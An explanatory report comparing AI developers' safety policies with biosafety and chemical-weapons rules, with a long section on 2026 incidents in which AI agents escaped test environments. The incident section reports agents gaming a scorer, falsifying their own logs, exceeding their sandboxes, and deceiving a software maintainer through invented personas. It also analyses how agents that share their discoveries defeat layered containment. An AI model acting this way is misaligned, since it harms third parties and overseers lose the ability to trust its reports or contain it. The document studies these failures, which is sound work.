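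Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so the ability to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Outside these cases, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

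The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company does little if the others soon produce a model with the same abilities, and it may do harm if they are less careful. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports an objection from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot provide enough assurance about the risk. Laboratories mostly avoid this problem because the institutions competing for NIH grants are under the same rules, whereas Anthropic copied the graded levels without having any authority over its competitors. A laboratory that can't provide BSL-3 conditions cannot do work that requires them merely because a rival might.

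Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to recognise the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Version 3 relies much more on developers' willingness than version 1 did.

### The levels and thresholds now

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for the safeguards around its existing models but no longer plans future safeguards as numbered levels, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid. For more dangerous models, it now thinks developers should make a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. A safety case is more flexible than a checklist, but it makes a breach harder to spot because two people can disagree about whether the same argument is strong enough.

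Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's other safety documents. A model crosses CB-1 if it gives people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recently qualified scientists could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

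For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those of ASL-3. For CB-2, it promises to apply safeguards of at least that strength to a wider range of uses, and to send governments proposals for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends a stricter CB-2 standard for the industry but does not promise to meet it. Under that standard, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to break the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

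In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, although without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had revised the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier to fit the threat better. It publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so outsiders can see how the wording changed, but they would need the full test results to know whether the model would have crossed the threshold under the earlier definition.

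According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has continued to work on its safeguards by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with the efforts of outside researchers who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. In October, it concluded that the system had met the goal of at least matching those efforts.

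The threshold for AI research has moved furthest. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. That means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

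Zinner notes that these statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The decision partly satisfies the first of the two conditions for delay. To meet the second, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which will be hard to find while several companies are at the frontier.

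### What other companies have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, which it applies separately to each kind of ability, so a model can be Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology. OpenAI has also applied a level before it was certain that a model had reached it. Its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

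*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scores the written policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons to support each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is in commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

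Stelling and colleagues use containment to mean security measures that stop people from stealing a model and stop a model from copying itself out. They group it under risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse and methods for proving that a system is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and combining the best commitments would give 54%. They found measures against loss of control especially undeveloped, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a company's containment is strong enough by its own standards.

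These are scores for documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that what companies write may differ from what they do. A company may take precautions it never promised, or break its promises, as CDC staff did when they ignored their own rule about signing for samples. The researchers scored whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and they had to use their own judgement. They measured young companies against the standards of industries with decades of practice, using a benchmark from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study. The comparison between companies is therefore more informative than the absolute scores, and a score of 18% does not mean that a company is taking 18% of the precautions it should. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34% is for the earlier policy, which had the stronger pledge.

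Stelling and colleagues noticed that several companies already measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. The warning is more pressing now because Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, has since made its promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing.

### Grading a hazard before it exists

Biologists usually classify a pathogen before they work with it, but an AI developer trains a model before finding out what it can do. By then, somebody could steal the weights, and staff may already have given the model tools and access to company systems. Anthropic recognized this difficulty in 2023, pointing out that the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. When it announced the policy, Anthropic expected to revise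 its levels often, in contrast to the "relatively stable BSL system".

One reply is that laboratories also handle material they haven't identified. When a hospital sends a sample from a patient with an unexplained fever, a careful laboratory treats it as dangerous until tests show otherwise. NIH's draft policy is similarly cautious about new agents with no risk group. By this reasoning, a developer that doesn't know what its new model can do should give it the strictest containment.

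Assuming the worst about a model whose dangers are uncertain works when the step up in safeguards is small. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4, when it applied the next level of safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them, and the burden was acceptable. The approach is much weaker for large steps, because it requires safeguards that can handle the worst case. Biologists already have BSL-4 laboratories, which can hold any pathogen they know of. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined, and according to RAND, nobody can yet build the strongest security that a very dangerous model might need. A laboratory without a suitable room can refuse a sample. The equivalent for a developer is to not train the model, and Anthropic has weakened its promise to hold back in this way.

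Assuming the worst is also a greater burden for a developer than for a laboratory. Unidentified samples are a small part of most laboratories' work, but every new frontier model is an unknown, so a company that followed the rule strictly would keep its most important product under maximum containment for as long as the doubt lasted. A laboratory can often end the doubt with a test that identifies the organism, but the biology tests on Claude have not resolved it in more than a year. Unlike pathogens, models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

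A developer is more like a laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits, than a hospital laboratory with an unknown sample. Both the developer and the gain-of-function laboratory make the hazard themselves and know what they started from. NIH has gain-of-function researchers start from the risk of the parent organism. A developer could similarly start from the abilities of its previous model, estimate what the extra training will add, and have safeguards ready for the upper end of that estimate before training starts. Version 1.0 included such forecasts before each training run, but Anthropic did not commit to acting on them.

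Anthropic's November 2026 decision on AI research comes closer to grading a hazard in advance, because the company declared a threshold met based on models it had not yet built. This suggests that a company can do so, at least roughly, if it accepts a forecast as sufficient evidence. The forecast may still be too low, and the company can find out only by testing the finished model, often with its safeguards off. That test needs containment strong enough for a model more capable than the company expected.

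## The 2026 escapes from AI test environments

In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during several tests of dangerous abilities, and the testers often learned of it days or months later. The models were running as agents, with software that let them run programs, open files and carry out long tasks by themselves. Most of the tests evaluated cybersecurity capabilities, with some safeguards turned off.

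"Escape" describes some of these cases better than others. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox that was supposed to be closed. Anthropic's models were in sandboxes that somebody had left open by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Only the agents' activity got out. The models themselves kept running on computers that staff could switch off, and there is no equivalent way to stop a spilled virus.

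### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, or "flag", as proof. An internal research model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

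Each agent had its own sandbox and was not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the others. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its released products. It also left out those products' standing instructions and automatic review. OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Without them, it relied on the sandboxes, network controls and general security monitoring.

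These barriers shared a weak component. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let all of them use one internal service that fetched it. Flaws in that service allowed agents to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. After another alarm on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The people in charge of the July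 response did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

Part of the difficulty is probably that a cybersecurity test is supposed to look like an attack. Staff who trace an alarm to such a test therefore have an innocent explanation for it, whereas a microbiologist who finds live anthrax outside containment has none.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate. They found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files on 20 July, told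 Hugging Face that day, and went public on 21 July.

The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained some internal data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers. The agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers, before OpenAI stopped them. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this as agents taking over "a large part of OpenAI", which is more than OpenAI's report supports.

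Hugging Face's chief executive thought OpenAI had no malicious intent. One of his engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That may be a fair description of motive, but the agents still caused a serious breach.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Only about 1,200 used the main message board, but they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took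 part.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident.

Within hours, the agents had found another way to work out the flags. They did not submit them because they had read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not raise their scores.

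Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined anyway because it might help the other agents. Some also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined. These entries were small tests aimed at the scoring program rather than at human investigators. Still, investigators of an AI incident have to consider whether the agents altered the logs, a problem that bacteria do not normally pose for laboratory investigators.

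The METR investigation was narrower than Spratt's government inquiry into Pirbright. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They spent six days at OpenAI and did not assess its safeguards or its response. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Much of that paid for AI agents to read the records, and the investigators call these agents "often-unreliable". METR thinks future investigations should go further. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

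One of the investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The agents did real damage that no human had directed, which is good evidence that it was a warning shot, but whether another will come before something worse is a guess.

### Sandboxes left open by mistake

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have had internet access. In six of those runs, models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

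All six involved test environments run by Irregular, a contractor. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access on. Neither company had checked, much like the organisations that shared the drains at Pirbright. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, although it kept the models' safety training.

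The three models behaved differently when they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Mythos 5 then used to get further in. Early on, its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it talked itself into believing that everything was simulated.
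- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, since the newest of the three was the only one to stop. A fourth case weakens this pattern. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the other three models. According to the Hindustan Times, that model tried to abort the task, failed, and went on to read a user's personal information. Anthropic found the case in August, in records that the first review had missed, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates it to January 2026. The Hindustan Times also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which is more harm than Anthropic described in July.

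Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Laboratories cannot calculate a failure rate of this kind, but Anthropic's figure may not be reliable, because it chose which records to search according to where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed the January case for that reason, and the mistake that left a sandbox open could also keep that sandbox's records out of the count. The rate is also a poor measure of how an exposed model behaves, because the total includes every run that might have had internet access, whether or not the model ever came across a real system.

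Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents in Irregular's environments. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes two further OpenAI cases, disclosed on 4 August, including one in which an agent broke into a real website. Meta announced its case two days later and gave few details. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* wrongly traces every incident revealed by then to Irregular, because the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own sandbox. ComplexDiscovery correctly separates that attack from the incidents in Irregular's environments.

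Irregular denied that there had been any "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This is true in a narrow sense, because the test environment was already open, but it is little comfort to the companies outside it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match between a fictional name and a real one to human oversight. The Record found that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and gave no total number of incidents. Without that total, Irregular's other customers cannot tell how common the fault was. The company lists Google as one of them, according to ITPro.

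### Internet access by design

AISI's case is the hardest to blame on a faulty barrier, because the institute chose to leave internet access on and have the developers' cybersecurity classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to measure what models could do with the tools of a capable human attacker. It tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

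In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

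Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused. The runs were therefore not independent trials, and these figures are not a fair estimate of how either model usually behaves.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it was not designed to protect people on the internet.

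It is unclear how far the agents understood what they were doing. AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, leaves open whether the model recognised that its targets were real people. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed no permitted solution existed. But other agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents, where internet access was a mistake, from AISI's, where it was deliberate. The distinction affects what to repair, because Anthropic and Irregular failed to enforce their rule, while AISI followed a rule that was out of date. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

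### Later disclosures

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested what AI agents do when a task has no solution. andreyex.ru's Russian-language report *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes how the company asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents started probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private records.

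Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it logged 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests to a test page. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. By then, OpenAI and AISI had published evidence that impossible tasks encourage this behaviour, so running one on the open internet, with orders never to stop, was a much less excusable mistake than it would have been in June.

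On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a near miss. An agent had written programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions.

An OpenAI agent reportedly accessed non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, in June, according to denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian article based on reporting by Science Focus. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether it had affected other government systems. In the same article, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic, says that some other incidents have not been made public.

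The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, keeps a wider count of reported loss-of-control incidents. According to the Hindustan Times, the count was 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made their announcements during this period, so some of the increase may come from people looking harder for incidents, a problem that also affects counts of laboratory infections.

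### How long people waited to be told

Two delays matter after an accident. One lasts until the people responsible discover it, and the other until they tell those affected.

| Incident | Activity began | Tester discovered it | Affected parties told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
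| Claude models at three organisations | April (earliest case) | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September | September |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

The testers gave notice fairly quickly once they knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic took three days, over a weekend. Anthropic would still have missed NIH's current requirement to report exposures at the two highest biosafety levels immediately, as well as the 24-hour limit in NIH's draft policy.

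Most of the delay came before anyone discovered the incidents, when a duty to report known incidents has no effect. Anthropic could not have reported its April incident in April, because nobody had looked. The two organisations it contacted in July had not noticed anything either. Laboratories are not always faster at noticing incidents. CDC's bird flu mix-up went unnoticed for 18 weeks.

NIH's proposed duty to report equipment failures, even when a backup held, might have helped more in the Hugging Face case. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of the system meant to contain them. Under a similar rule, it would have had to tell an outside body six days before the attack. That body could then have asked why the tests were restarting on 7 July, though it might also have filed the report and done nothing.

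### Leaks, dangerous animals and security failures

Many people have compared the incidents to laboratory leaks. In a column for Business Standard, a Harvard economist compares the Hugging Face attack to a possible leak of Covid-19 from a laboratory in Wuhan, and blames human error and hubris for both. He acknowledges that the Wuhan leak is unproven, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. Pirbright is a better one, because people there, as at OpenAI, knew that something was wrong with the containment and carried on.

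In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) satirizes AI companies by imagining virology laboratories that behave like them. The laboratories' new viruses infect a competitor and later the government of Australia, while the owners boast about how dangerous the next ones will be. After each episode, an increasingly alarmed member of the public asks why nobody is regulating these people. Her point is that real virologists have to obey institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while others accuse them of being unable to regulate themselves.

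She is right that the rules differ. A laboratory that had lost control of a dangerous biological agent in May and June would have found it much harder to restart the same work in July without anyone else's agreement. Her claim that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks" is too strong, because regulated laboratories at Pirbright and the CDC also ignored known problems. The satire also treats the AI agents' break-ins as infections. An infection can spread on its own, whereas most of the agents' activity ended when somebody cut off their access or stopped the run. But on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator control by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

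An *Economist* article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?*, draws on the law on wild animals. American criminal law depends heavily on intention, so there may be no crime if nobody meant to hack anyone, and the victim's ability to sue is also limited. Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI proposes strict liability, which makes whoever carries out a risky activity responsible for any harm it causes, however careful they were, just as someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does.

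Unlike the laboratory comparison, this one accounts for a model that actively tests its containment, as a tiger tests its fence. Liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions without waiting for a regulator to specify them. But it depends on victims knowing who harmed them, and two of Anthropic's three victims did not know they had been harmed. Anthropic found them by voluntarily searching its own records, which a company might be less willing to do if it had to pay damages for every incident it found. It is also unclear which company would be liable when Anthropic supplies the model and Irregular runs the test environment. And a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so good containment is still necessary.

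The third view is that these were ordinary security failures. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an employee of the security company Forescout argues that the real lesson is about unintended routes out of controlled environments, which security staff have dealt with for decades. Anthropic similarly said in July that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. Both companies have an interest in this view, since Forescout sells security and Anthropic sells the models.

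It fits the Irregular cases fairly well, because the internet was on when it should have been off and a simple check would have found the fault. It explains much less of the AISI case, in which the network was working as intended and an agent deceived real people. By September, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic itself was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5. The Hugging Face attack also required more than a configuration error, since the agents found several previously unknown flaws. An ordinary misconfigured network may sit harmlessly for years until an attacker finds it, but in these tests the tester had put a skilled attacker inside the network and asked it to look for weaknesses.

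### A hazard that looks for a way out

Pathogens are carried passively out of a laboratory by air, water, needles and people, so engineers can list the likely routes and block them. The agents in these tests actively searched for a way out because getting out was useful for the task. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Anthropic found that its models were doing what the test required and saw no sign that they had goals of their own, which suggests that a model can be hard to contain even if it has no desire for freedom.

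Successive barriers can give much less protection when agents share what they find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a first barrier and a 1 in 100 chance of getting through a second. If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that at least one gets through both is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1200, or about 1.2%. Suppose instead that any agent that gets through the first barrier tells the others how. The chance that at least one gets through it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. All 1,200 can then try the second barrier, and at least one will almost certainly succeed. The overall risk is therefore about 70%, even though neither barrier has become weaker.

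Repairs also protect less against AI agents than against viruses. The repaired drains at Pirbright held because the virus could only go where the pipes took it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found in early July, and within days its agents were using others. Fixing the fault that caused the last accident is often enough to prevent another, but when a capable agent is searching for weaknesses, the next one matters just as much, because the agent may find it before the engineers do.

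A good record is also weaker evidence for a sandbox than for a safety cabinet. A cabinet that has worked for ten years and passes inspection will probably keep containing bacteria, but a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, because the new model is better at finding flaws. AISI learned this about its policy on internet access. To test a sandbox properly, a developer needs an attacker at least as good as the model it will hold, and for the newest model there may not be one.

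Laboratories have experience with hazards that think, because biosecurity deals with thieves and dishonest employees. In this respect, an agent in a sandbox is more like an untrustworthy employee than a microbe. Biosecurity rules restrict what people can reach, require records of who did what, and are designed to work even if some people misbehave, so they are probably a better model for sandboxes than rules about needles and air flow. But they were written for a few people working at human speed, and OpenAI's agents could number in the hundreds and share each discovery immediately.

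Because agents pursue goals, testers also have a means of control that microbiologists lack. Testers can remove impossible tasks, state clearly which systems are off limits, and let an agent give up. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. The 93% figure from the Hugging Face incident suggests that removing the unsolvable tasks would have prevented much of the trouble there. It would not have prevented all of it, since some of AISI's agents broke the limits even when they had a permitted solution. AISI concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

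## Restricted release of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test models with their cybersecurity filters off because they trusted the institute. During 2026 both companies also trusted selected businesses, governments and researchers with models that refuse fewer requests than the public versions. US law has long restricted who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but under that law the government decides whom to trust.

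### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

In 1995 a US court convicted a microbiologist of fraud for buying three vials of plague bacteria under false pretenses. The case showed how easily people could legally obtain dangerous biological agents. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring a list of these agents and rules for transferring them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress tightened the rules and barred certain categories of people from access.

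The list now has 63 agents and toxins, including anthrax, smallpox, ricin and the foot-and-mouth virus that escaped from Pirbright. Officials review it at least every two years. CDC regulates the agents that cause disease in people, and the Department of Agriculture regulates those that affect animals and plants. Since 2012 the list has also had a top tier for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

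Any organisation that wants to hold a listed agent must register, and 230 had done so in 2024. Each must have a responsible official who answers for its compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official User Manual* allows only one at a time, with an approved alternate for absences. The official must have authority to act for the organisation and work within a reasonable distance of the registered rooms, because a telephone or video link is not enough.

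Everyone who will have access, including the responsible official, also needs a personal security check. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the process. The responsible official names the person in an application, and the government issues a unique number. The person fills in a form, the official reviews and signs it, and the organisation sends it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. The FBI looks for legal grounds to exclude the person, and the programme uses the result to decide whether to authorise access. The check can find a disqualifying record but not a plan that somebody has kept secret.

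Even when one approved organisation transfers select agents to another, the recipient must first request authorisation, using a form listed in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*. The government uses a national database to track who holds which agents.

Federal Select Agent Program inspectors made 196 visits in 2024 and may arrive unannounced. They grade faults, and under the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, repeated minor faults can count as more serious ones. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration. It can also refer cases to investigators, which can lead to fines or criminal penalties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* provides for administrative review. Organisations must promptly report any theft, loss or release.

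The Federal Select Agent Program reports no confirmed theft from a registered organisation since 2003, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness among the public from this work. This is a good record, although it comes from the regulator and would miss any theft that nobody noticed. Laboratories still reported 11 infections with select agents between 2004 and 2010, and CDC, which helps run the programme, mishandled anthrax in its own laboratory in 2014.

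### Limits on chemicals by type and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also regulates by quantity. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them.

Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient in both mustard gas and inks. Governments must declare plants that handle more than a tonne of it in a year, and the thresholds are lower for the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Declarations start at 30 tonnes a year and inspections at 200.

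The treaty therefore allows large amounts of a dangerous chemical if it has many harmless uses, and concentrates on the biggest producers. This should make it a better precedent than the pathogen rules for a general-purpose AI model, but only if there is a measure of quantity for models equivalent to tonnes.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

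Project Glasswing gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

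By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding so many shows that the model was useful, but it is weaker evidence of better security, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. Anthropic acknowledged that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

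It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore chose partners largely by how much the world would gain from protecting them, whereas the FBI check is used only to exclude people.

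### One model under different safeguards

In the same post, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It said it had not yet built such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic largely avoided the problem with Fable 5 by giving up precision. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to vetted partners, but stricter classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that when a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry triggers them, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic product manager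 said that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

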